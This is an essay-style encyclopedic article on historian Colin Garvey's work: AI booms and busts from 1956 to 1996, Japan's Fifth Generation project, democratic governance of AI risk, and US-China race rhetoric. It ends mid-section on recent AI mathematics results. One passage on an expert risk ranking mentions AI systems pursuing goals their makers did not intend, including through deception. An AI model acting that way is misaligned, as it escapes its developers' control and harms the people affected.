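# Colin Garvey on AI hype and the democratic governance of AI risk

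## Who is Colin Garvey, and what does Garvey think is wrong with the debate on AI risk?

Colin Garvey, who also publishes as Shunryu Colin Garvey, is an American historian of artificial intelligence (AI) and a scholar of science and technology studies (STS). STS is the social science that examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Garvey argues that promises and threats drove AI's early booms more than results did, and that the risks of AI come from who makes the decisions about it. Most of this work appeared between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

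### Career and works

Garvey graduated from Vassar College in 2008 and went to Japan to teach English in schools in Niigata Prefecture. There Garvey took up Zen meditation and became the disciple of a temple priest, according to *American Buddhist priest, sociologist working for regional revitalization in Japan*, a July 2021 profile in The Mainichi newspaper. Garvey then earned a doctorate in STS at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, though it is unclear when the degree began. *HAI Fellow Colin Garvey* (2020), an interview on the website of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), gives 2014, while The Mainichi reports that Garvey returned to the United States in 2012 and studied for seven years. Both accounts fit a doctorate in 2019. Garvey then spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at HAI and at Stanford's Center for International Security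 and Cooperation, and returned to Japan in October 2020 to complete training for the priesthood.

Garvey's main historical works are *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), on American AI from 1956 to 1996, and a 2019 article in the *Pacific Historical Review* on Japan's Fifth Generation project, the national computing and AI programme of the 1980s. In 2020 Garvey and Chandler Maskal published an analysis of the tone of news coverage of AI. In 2021 Garvey published an article on Mortimer Taube, an early critic of AI, and edited a double issue of *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*. *Introducing "AI & its Discontents"* describes the opening essay of that issue as a review of more than sixty years of AI criticism.

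Garvey also planned to turn the doctoral thesis into a book, *Terminated?*. Stanford HAI's undated profile, *Shunryu Colin Garvey*, describes the manuscript as under review. Garvey's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), from January of that year, lists the book as in preparation, with a new subtitle. It also lists two unfinished papers critical of "AI ethics". Zotero's profile, *Shunryu Garvey*, also undated, describes Garvey as being at a Zen temple in Niigata and working on a book about the governance of AI.

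### Utopia, dystopia and inevitability

STS scholars tend to distrust technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adjust. They look for the people and institutions whose choices shaped a technology. Garvey applied this approach to privacy in the interview with Stanford HAI. When a company trains an AI model on people's data without their consent, one can call it an ethical problem, but Garvey thinks that label doesn't hint at a solution. Garvey prefers to say that the company made a decision with nobody present to defend the public's right to privacy, a description that at least suggests where to intervene.

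Garvey's criticism of the wider debate follows from the same approach. Garvey (2017), in *AI Risk Mitigation through Democratic Governance*, a short paper for a conference on AI, ethics and society in February 2018, began with Elon Musk, who had called AI more dangerous than North Korea's nuclear weapons, and Mark Zuckerberg, who had defended it as more or less risk-free. Garvey argued that both camps leave people with nothing to do about risk, utopians because they see none and dystopians because they see only existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Garvey partly blamed the order of events. AI researchers had historically paid little attention to risk, and the subject reached the newspapers in 2014 through Stephen Hawking's warnings about the end of humanity, after which more nuanced views struggled to get a hearing.

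By 2020 Garvey had added a political argument. People in both camps often speak as if machines smarter than humans will arrive whatever anyone does, because markets demand them or because they are the next step in evolution. If they are right, the public has nothing to discuss except how to adapt. Garvey told Stanford HAI that this talk of inevitability helps those who profit from AI and sidelines those at risk. Garvey gave the example of the rivalry with China, in which a supposed lack of choice was used to justify more spending on military AI.

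Garvey's account of the utopians is more convincing than his account of the pessimists. His standard example of a dystopian book is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but its subtitle is "Paths, Dangers, Strategies", and a fatalist would be unlikely to offer strategies. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought nothing could help. Some of those who fear extinction also trace the danger to careless organisations and to races between companies and armies, which are social causes of the kind Garvey wants people to examine.

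The complaint still describes popular debate well, though. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews with experts who thought that films and books had polarised views of AI, and that vivid stories of superintelligence might distract from more pressing matters. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (September 2026) describes a debate that people often present as a choice between utopia and apocalypse.

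### Who defines the risks

Garvey's doctoral thesis, *Averting a.i. catastrophe* (Garvey, 2019), extends the argument from the press to AI experts. AI scientists and entrepreneurs had long dismissed public concern as the irrational fear of people misled by the media, a belief that Garvey elsewhere calls "Terminator Syndrome". The thesis directs suspicion at the experts instead. If society lets technical experts decide what counts as a risk, it is likely to adopt their hype too, and someone who overrates a machine's abilities will also misjudge how it can go wrong. Society will also adopt their habit of looking for danger only in the technology. An engineer who examines a risky system looks for a fault in its design or training, and the job doesn't include asking who ordered the system, who paid for it or who had no say in the matter.

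For this reason Garvey observed AI researchers at their conferences and interviewed them, but treated them as part of what needed explaining. The thesis also covers the owners and users of AI and the people they use it on. Garvey concludes that the dangers grow out of technocratic decision making, in which technical experts and their funders decide without the people affected. In Garvey's account, a small elite stands to gain from AI while a majority bears the danger, so that "one person's risk is another's profit". The thesis ends with a twenty-point framework for finding and removing the barriers to better decisions.

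The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, which the philosopher Huw Price (2024) retells in *Big bang, low bar*, supports half of this. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals on the booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. The fatal error was in who made the final decision, as Garvey would expect. But the experts had defined the risk correctly, and in purely technical terms.

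Price concludes instead from the case that we should listen to the people who know the system, especially when they bring bad news, and disregard attacks on their motives unless those attacks bear on their credibility. This is a reason to be careful about applying Garvey's argument about profit. An AI company may well gain from talk of all-powerful machines, since it makes the product sound valuable, but that doesn't settle whether such machines would be dangerous.

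### The AI risk horizon

To move the debate away from its two extremes, Garvey mapped seven dimensions of risk, and the thesis calls this map the "AI risk horizon". The conference paper lists the dimensions as military, political, economic, social, environmental, psychophysiological and spiritual, and describes the first four. For each dimension, Garvey asks who creates the risk and who has to live with it.

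Garvey's example of military risk was autonomous weapons rather than the killer robots of film. The United States, China and Russia were leading their development, and journalists were already writing of an arms race with China. The political example was the 2016 American presidential election, in which news feeds and search results kept voters among people who agreed with them, right-wing groups used AI to spread false stories, and campaigns aimed messages at the groups easiest to manipulate. For social risk, Garvey cited research showing that systems that learn from human data also learn human prejudice, and a report by the news organisation ProPublica on discrimination by software used in criminal sentencing.

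Garvey gives figures only for the economic dimension. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of the American workforce was at risk of automation. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the share at 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Garvey took the gap as a sign of how uncertain the experts were, but much of it comes from a difference in method. Frey and Osborne assessed whole occupations, while Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn assessed the separate tasks within each job, and many jobs that look easy to automate include some tasks that are not.

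Three of these four examples have since become common public worries. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed Americans and Britons in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) that bias, misinformation and job losses were among the risks people found most pressing. In 2026, Jacobin put extreme disruption of the labour market and dangers to security at the top of its list of threats. The arms race had become one of Garvey's main subjects by 2020, when Garvey warned that a decades-long cold war with China over AI would be a race to the bottom. This shows that Garvey picked subjects that lasted, but not how large the harms have turned out to be.

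Garvey called the seventh dimension "spiritual" in the conference paper and "existential" in the 2019 thesis. Garvey did not drop the earlier concern, and in 2020 told Stanford HAI of a risk of profound spiritual suffering among young people who see a bleak future and little meaning in it. But the change matters because it gives extinction a place on the list, after the military, political and economic risks. Garvey doesn't deny that AI could end humanity, and traces that risk, like the others, to decisions that a few people make for everyone.

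### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Garvey's map matters more if people can't or don't worry about extinction and everything else at once, as critics of the extinction debate have long said. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, call this the "distraction hypothesis" and tested it in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

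The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Worry about present harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. It rose less in the third, and that rise was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction but falls just short of significance after the same correction. The third experiment, the largest with 4,800 participants, found no such drop, and people in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

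This is good evidence against one version of the claim, that one worry displaces another in readers' minds. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay from the side that takes extinction seriously, grants that this sometimes happens but advises readers to assume in general that it doesn't. The essay adds that Hoes had called extinction fears "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result, so any bias of hers would have favored the opposite finding. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

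Garvey's version of the claim concerns how a public conversation developed over several years and who gets a hearing in it. Showing people five headlines on a screen can't test that. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so a government may act on only one risk even if its citizens worry about many. The UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks and disinformation, though it conceded that nobody can rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the warning, argues that a focus on immediate harms can also be inadequate, because neither that focus nor the split between utopia and dystopia captures what AI may do to people in the global South. Studies of budgets and agendas are still needed to find out whether attention to extinction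 has taken money or laws away from other harms.

There is also evidence that extinction is a poor subject for rousing the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't see themselves in a story about human extinction. Garvey hoped in 2017 that a wider list of risks would bring more people into the discussion, and these tests give some reason to think it would.

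### A list is not a ranking

Those who put extinction first can accept all seven dimensions and still object that a longer list does not show which risk is worst. Their objection rests on a principle Price states, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure for a crew of seven. For a technology that might threaten eight billion people, Price takes commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough guide to the most risk anyone could accept. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent, which is half a million times Price's limit. One can doubt the 5 percent, and a flight is an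 odd unit for comparison with a whole technology, but the estimate would have to be too high by that factor for the risk to fall within the limit.

A familiar weakness of the principle is that if tiny chances of huge disasters count, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities AI researchers give are far from tiny. Price also recommends that governments work on short-term and long-term dangers together, partly because decisions now may narrow the choices available later. Garvey would have little reason to disagree with that recommendation.

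PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports on an expert panel that ranked risks by severity and by probability of catastrophe, and put "dangerous capabilities" first on both. The term covers AI systems that could do mass harm, for instance through deception, weapons development or cyberattacks. Garvey could fairly object that experts have once again chosen the categories and done the ranking. Yet the panel's definition includes a way disaster could happen that Garvey's four worked examples leave out, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Changing who makes the decisions would not by itself remove that danger, since a laboratory under full public control could build such a system by mistake.

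## How did promises and threats drive the AI booms and busts of 1956 to 1996?

Most histories of AI divide it into booms, when expectations and funding are high, and the winters that follow, when both are low. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey follows the Japanese AI developer Yutaka Matsuo in counting three booms, and covers the first two. Garvey attributes both to the way AI researchers raised money. In the first boom they promised what their machines would soon do, and in the second they warned of what would happen if Japan built such machines first.

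Garvey takes the idea of a promise from linguistics, where it means an act that commits the speaker to a future course of action, and treats a threat as roughly equivalent. The theory fits the cases loosely, since the main promisers called their statements predictions, and warning of another country's plans doesn't commit the speaker to anything. But the argument about funding requires only that promises and threats both rest on the claim that powerful machines are close, and that both give funders a reason to pay before anyone can check that claim.

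### The first boom

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the US Department of Defense responded in 1958 by forming the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Around the same time, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell addressed the Operations Research Society of America, which had close ties to the military. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music. They added that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future".

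The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that such statements were magnificent but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they had a duty to speak, because they wanted intellectual leaders to think about developments only a decade away. Garvey argues that the predictions influenced powerful people. ARPA began to pay attention to AI, and for the next decade funded Simon, Newell and other pioneers at unprecedented levels.

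The historian Thomas Haigh describes AI's funding differently in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, but most of it went to MIT and Stanford. Carnegie Mellon, where Simon and Newell worked, started well behind and won substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT and later returned there, and the agency supported well-connected groups without formal competition or any commitment to specific results. If Simon and Newell's predictions had persuaded ARPA to fund AI, one would expect the two men to have been among the first to receive its money, so connections explain the pattern better. Haigh does accept that promises mattered, because AI produced little that anyone could sell in its first decades and the field depended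 on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was near.

The promises also frightened people. In 1960, as Haigh recounts, Simon declared that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations. Americans called the mixture of computers and automatic machinery "cybernation", and President Kennedy described unemployment caused by technology as the major domestic challenge of the decade. In 1964 President Johnson set up a national committee on it. Garvey says that the AI pioneers contributed directly to this alarm, and cites a government bibliography of over 800 publications on automation and related developments between 1956 and 1963. The bibliography covered automation in general, so it shows how worried people were but not how much of the worry was due to AI.

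By the late 1960s the promised machines had not appeared, and the fear faded. The AI scientist Hans Moravec later recalled that researchers had promised ARPA far too much in their first proposals and delivered much less. They felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. Eventually, he said, ARPA felt duped and cut some researchers' contracts from two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

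Moravec's account is the best evidence for Garvey's thesis, because it comes from inside the field and explains why the promises grew. Researchers still feel the same pressure. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and many admitted that they often have to exaggerate slightly to secure funds. The founders may have been more sincere. Kelly's dissertation on Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as ideologically committed to the largest claims about what technology would do to society. Sincere promises can raise as much money as cynical ones, but they are harder to prevent, because a rule against deliberate exaggeration won't restrain people who believe what they are saying.

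### Was there a first winter?

Garvey writes that AI then lost its credibility and entered its first winter. Haigh doubts that this winter happened, citing the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after the supposed worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, compared with about ten who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched the field.

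Haigh accepts that the cuts may have hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. Garvey's two witnesses to the crash, Moravec and Edward Feigenbaum, were both at Stanford, which had one of those laboratories. Membership figures measure interest, not money, so funding could have fallen while the field grew. But membership probably would not have tripled in five years if the field had lost its credibility.

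The cuts also had causes other than disappointment. During the Vietnam War, Congress grew worried that the military had too much power over university research. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* identifies as section 203 of Public Law 91-121, tightened the requirement that defence research show military relevance. In 1973, according to Haigh, Congress explicitly barred ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs.

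The usual explanation for the AI bust in Britain is a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language researchers should talk to journalists, quotes his verdict that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised", which is much like Garvey's account. But Haigh writes that the Science Research Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and research on the brain, and opposed only the ambition to unite them in a science of machine intelligence. It remains unclear whether the report affected funding abroad.

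AI's problems were harder than the pioneers had realised. When researchers analysed central tasks such as planning and game playing, they found that many belonged to classes for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) treats such mathematical limits as a necessary but not sufficient condition of each of the two busts. Haigh adds that the computer industry had always relied on futuristic hype, and that experts also made overoptimistic predictions about graphics, databases and scientific computing, which researchers in those areas eventually surpassed. This is awkward for Garvey, because if promises mattered more than results, those fields should have had winters too.

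### How Feigenbaum sold the second boom

Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, planned to revive AI with expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists, such as chemists or doctors, to problems in one narrow field. Japan's exports of cars and electronics had alarmed American business and government, and Garvey argues that Feigenbaum saw a chance to use that alarm to raise money for AI. Funders who no longer believed American promises about AI might still believe that Japan would fulfil them.

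Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) consulted Feigenbaum and other Western experts while planning its national Fifth Generation computing project. When MITI announced the project at a conference in Tokyo in 1981, Feigenbaum gave a keynote speech that praised its prospects and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

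In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published the warning as a book, *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was becoming more important to national wealth than material resources, and that Japan, with few natural resources, had to build a knowledge industry. They saw its AI project as a bid to become the world's dominant industrial power, and warned that without a large project of its own, the United States would become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". The AI scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out in a review that leading American researchers had said in 1958 that much the same abilities were nearly within reach.

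Four large Western programmes followed. These are Garvey's figures for them and for the Japanese project:

| Programme | Who ran it | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project | Japan's MITI | $500 million over ten years |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | A for-profit consortium of 13 American companies | No figure given |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | DARPA | $1 billion over ten years |
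| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion over five years |
| Alvey | United Kingdom | $500 million |

The three public programmes in the West together cost six times as much as the project that provoked them. In *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), Garvey later called the episode an arms race and drew lessons from it for the rivalry with China.

Other historians also connect the programmes to Japan. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the programming language the Japanese adopted, traces both MCC and ESPRIT to the Fifth Generation project. Feigenbaum's influence is less certain. Garvey relies on Feigenbaum's recollection that the book had "a huge influence" on Strategic Computing and won over congressional staff, but an author is not the best judge of his own book's influence. British civil servants and academics had already attended the Tokyo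 conference two years before the book came out.

The threat was also more plausible in 1983 than Garvey's title suggests. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt, in *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), writes that Japan had come to dominate the market for memory chips with the help of an earlier project that MITI funded and coordinated. This recent example gave Americans reason to fear that MITI would do the same with computers, though they turned out to be wrong.

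### The Fifth Generation project

MITI launched the project in 1982. According to Nilsson (2013), in *The Japanese Create a Stir*, it aimed to produce computers that could draw inferences from large stores of knowledge and communicate with people in natural language. A central institute, ICOT, did much of the work with staff from Japanese computer and electronics companies. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

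ICOT based its machines on logic programming. In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules and asks a question, and the computer searches for a proof of the answer, rather than following steps the programmer has listed, as in ordinary programming. For example, from the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cara's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Cara's grandparent. If one line of search fails, it goes back and tries another. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, describes the technical goal as "parallel inference", in which many processors share this kind of work.

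In a later evaluation, Feigenbaum and colleagues reported that the hardware reached 150 million logical inferences per second, within the planned range, and praised the parallel machines' programming system. But ICOT built applications only as demonstrations. The manufacturers grew disenchanted because customers saw few effective applications and because the project relied on Prolog, a language outside the mainstream.

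*Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* gives a more theoretical reason for failure: nobody can reduce all computing to logic programming. A logic program is guaranteed to find a solution only if it can undo wrong choices, but a program that acts in the world often can't. A cash machine, for example, can't take back the money it has paid out and try a different step. This is a good argument against making logic the foundation of all computing, but it doesn't explain why customers had so little use for the narrower applications. The manufacturers' complaints are more informative about that.

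Garvey defends the project in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation*, a 2019 article in the *Pacific Historical Review*. He calls it the first large national AI project free from military influence and corporate profit motives, and describes it as open, international and aimed at public goods. It included no plans for commercial products. Garvey argues that the project looked like a failure because the standards for judging research were changing. Large-scale state funding of American science was giving way to a private, market-led system, in which research that produced no products was hard to defend.

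People close to the project support part of this. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told Creative Computing (1984) that anyone who wanted short-term benefits didn't need a national project, since individual companies could handle that work. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, say that industrial competitiveness was never the goal. They judge the project by its own primary aim, basic research to benefit the international community, and conclude that it succeeded. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, adds that American visitors didn't see their own concerns reflected in the work and didn't recognise that the Japanese had different objectives.

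Other accounts of the project's aims are less idealistic. Donahue also describes it as an effort to overtake the American computer industry, and Hewitt writes that MITI hoped to leapfrog the United States and show that Japan could innovate as well as copy. Shapiro (1992), evaluating the project, recalled that national prestige had been a goal from the start. These aims are compatible with open basic research, since a ministry can publish its results and still hope that its own industry will profit from them first. But given these aims, "free from corporate profit motives" is too strong, especially as the manufacturers were member-owners of ICOT and were disappointed when customers didn't want the results.

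Garvey's story of a shift from the state to the market also needs qualification, because three of the four Western responses were public programmes. Glickman (2024), in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, argues that government intervention has sustained the technology industry since its beginnings, and that only the form of the relationship between government, companies and universities has changed. Garvey's complaint of unequal treatment is easier to accept. American computer scientists called the Japanese project a failure, but Garvey writes that nobody held MCC, Strategic Computing, Alvey or ESPRIT to the same standard. One person at a Strategic Computing conference considered that programme a success already, because "We've got the money."

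### The second bust

Expert systems reached the market in the 1980s and disappointed many buyers. The AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote in 1986 that it was unfair to blame managers for failing to sell a product that didn't perform as promised. Haigh doubts that there was a first AI winter but accepts that there was a second. His *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how sales slumped, investors stopped funding start-ups and research grants became harder to get. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999.

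Even so, Haigh found no sign that universities stopped teaching AI, and companies went on using rule-based software under other names, such as "business logic". Galanos objects to the "AI winter" metaphor partly because AI is a bundle of applications that continue to develop even when funders lose faith in the field.

This bust has rival explanations too. According to *NLP Meets the World*, the computer scientist James Hendler traced it partly to the American government's cuts in the 1970s and partly to fading recognition of AI's successes. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) models a business cycle in which demand recovers quickly after a slump, companies race to satisfy it, and the rush ends in another bust. This cycle doesn't require a threat from abroad, but hype and reputation shape demand in the model, so the promises that Garvey describes could still play a large part.

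The second boom collapsed as the 1980s closed, and Japan's economy followed in the early 1990s. Garvey places AI's lowest point in 1996, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue by four points to two, a year before losing the rematch. Garvey goes too far in calling Deep Blue an advanced expert system and in describing AI at that time as little more than a morass of broken promises and empty threats. Deep Blue owed most of its strength to searching enormous numbers of positions, not to rules taken from experts. Haigh reports that in the same year the company NCR began to build Bell Labs' neural networks, programs that learn from examples, into commercial machines for reading cheques. Mainstream AI researchers had largely dismissed neural networks by the mid-1970s, but they were the technology behind the third boom.

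## Is the deep learning boom a repeat of the earlier ones?

Deep learning, the method behind the third boom, trains neural networks with many layers on very large amounts of data. Garvey's published comments on it are short and predate ChatGPT. In March 2018 Garvey credited neural networks with recent breakthroughs in image recognition, Go and poker. Garvey observed that busts had always followed booms, and that promises were "already turning to threats" as the United States and China began an arms race. But Garvey thought the threat from China, unlike the one from Japan, "may have some substance behind it". China's government had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to combine military and civilian research. Garvey didn't predict whether or when the third boom would end.

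In May 2020 Garvey told Stanford HAI that people had debated automation widely in the 1950s and 1960s and AI again in the 1980s, but forgot each debate when AI crashed. The 1980s debate included social scientists' panels on AI's effects at a 1984 ACM meeting. Concern about nuclear technology was more constant, and Garvey thinks it influenced how that industry developed. In 2021, introducing the journal issue on AI's critics, Garvey called the field "amnesiac" because its researchers look only to what computers can't do yet and have written most of its history themselves.

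People may not forget their concerns about AI this time. Americans stopped worrying about "cybernation" in the late 1960s because the promised machines hadn't appeared. A fall in the share prices of AI companies wouldn't remove the systems already in use, so people would have less reason to stop arguing about them.

### Mortimer Taube and the charge of fraud

Garvey responds to this amnesia by revisiting the early critics, above all Mortimer Taube. Taube directed research divisions at the Library of Congress and later ran a successful data-processing business. In his book *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), he called thinking machines a "scientific aberration" like astrology. He rejected the belief that the brain is nothing but a machine and that another machine can therefore simulate it, and he argued that AI researchers made this belief look established by citing one another.

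Taube also argued that AI needed critics from outside the field. An experiment can expose a false theory in physics, but he thought no experiment could settle claims about thinking machines. Editors, reviewers and government officials shared the field's assumptions, so they could criticise only its details. He concluded that somebody had to judge the whole enterprise, since the public was paying for expensive computers.

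Garvey's study focuses on Taube's attack on the General Problem Solver, an early program by Simon and Newell, who presented it as a simulation of how people solve many kinds of problems. In *New Article on History of AI Criticism* (2021), a message announcing the study to historians of computing, Garvey concludes that much of the criticism remains relevant despite technical changes in AI. Garvey values Taube as an insider who criticised the field on behalf of the public.

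Garvey goes further in the 2021 introduction and writes that the AI pioneers were "defrauding everyone", including their military funders. This is too strong, since fraud normally requires intent to deceive. Garvey adds that Taube distinguished the makers of thinking machines, who apparently believed they were doing science, from a forger, who knows that a painting is fake. The charge better fits the researchers Moravec described, who knew they had fallen short and promised more anyway.

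### Promises and rivalry still raise money

The deep learning boom resembles the earlier ones more in how it raises money than in whether it keeps its promises or how it ends. In 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. He said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Feigenbaum had made much the same argument about Japan.

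Alexandr Wang of Scale AI warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Palantir's Alex Karp argued that either America or its adversaries would own AI. Both companies won large defence contracts in this period, and the Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. AI was also improving quickly, so the timing doesn't prove that the warnings caused the increase.

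Companies now use the threat of Chinese competition to ask for less regulation as well as more money. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, warned that it would let China take the lead. Domestic interests of this kind are common in arms races. In an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), the war scholar Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real geopolitical need does.

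But rivalry with China can't explain most of the money in this boom. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, about seven times the Pentagon's AI request for 2024. Private investors mainly want profits. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, calls Anthropic's stock market launch the biggest in history. As Garvey would say, buying such shares means trusting a promise about the future, but the buyers can try the company's products first, while ARPA had much less to examine in 1958.

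### Japan then and China now

In June 2020 Garvey presented the paper on the first AI arms race to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, describing the rivalry with China as the second such race between the United States and a rising Asian economic power. Two weeks earlier Garvey had told Stanford HAI that the Cold War showed arms races don't really have winners. American officials were then funding "AI with American values". Garvey replied that if those were the values of the market, China now shared them. Garvey said democracy set America apart and wanted technology companies to build on it.

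China resembles 1980s Japan less than this comparison suggests. The Fifth Generation project was small and civilian, and Japan was an American ally, whereas China is a military rival whose AI plans cover its whole economy. Garvey was right in 2018 to take China more seriously, though the essay overstates China's goal in AI by calling it "world domination". Transformer describes the goal as becoming a world leader.

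The United States also has more of the resources needed for a race to AGI than China does. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) puts it ahead in the most advanced models, computing infrastructure and investment, but behind in adoption and public trust. China has concentrated on using existing models in its economy and government. Its main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI, Transformer reports, and its government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build AGI, has raised around $2 billion.

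One mistake of the 1980s seems to be happening again. Americans misjudged the purpose of Japan's project, and many now fear that China is racing to build AGI, though there is little evidence that it is. Even without joining such a race, China could become dangerous through military AI or gain an advantage by using AI more widely. Its aims may also change. The five-year plan it released in March 2026 includes exploring ways to develop general AI, though in cautious terms.

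Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, draws a different lesson from Japan's history than Garvey does. In the Bennett School anthology, he warns that middle powers lose influence if they become complacent about new technology. A government could follow both lessons by investing in AI without treating another country's progress as a reason to drop safeguards.

Talk of a race makes safeguards harder to agree on. When the American government published a plan in 2025 that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the plan made life difficult for people in China who wanted safety rules. Relations have since improved a little. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and in November President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some guardrails, without giving details.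 This supports Garvey's view that an arms race is not inevitable, but the evidence will remain weak until the talks produce commitments each side can check.

### What happened to Simon and Newell's predictions?

The claim that AI doesn't keep its promises looked strongest in the 1990s and looks much weaker now. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* quotes shortened versions of three predictions from 1958, all due within ten years. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* gives the fuller wording and includes a fourth prediction, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

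The chess prediction came true about thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their 1997 rematch. Garvey accepts that this fulfilled the promise.

The prediction about a new theorem arguably came true in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. It had clearly come true by 2026, given the results that Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis,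 a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly prime numbers occur.

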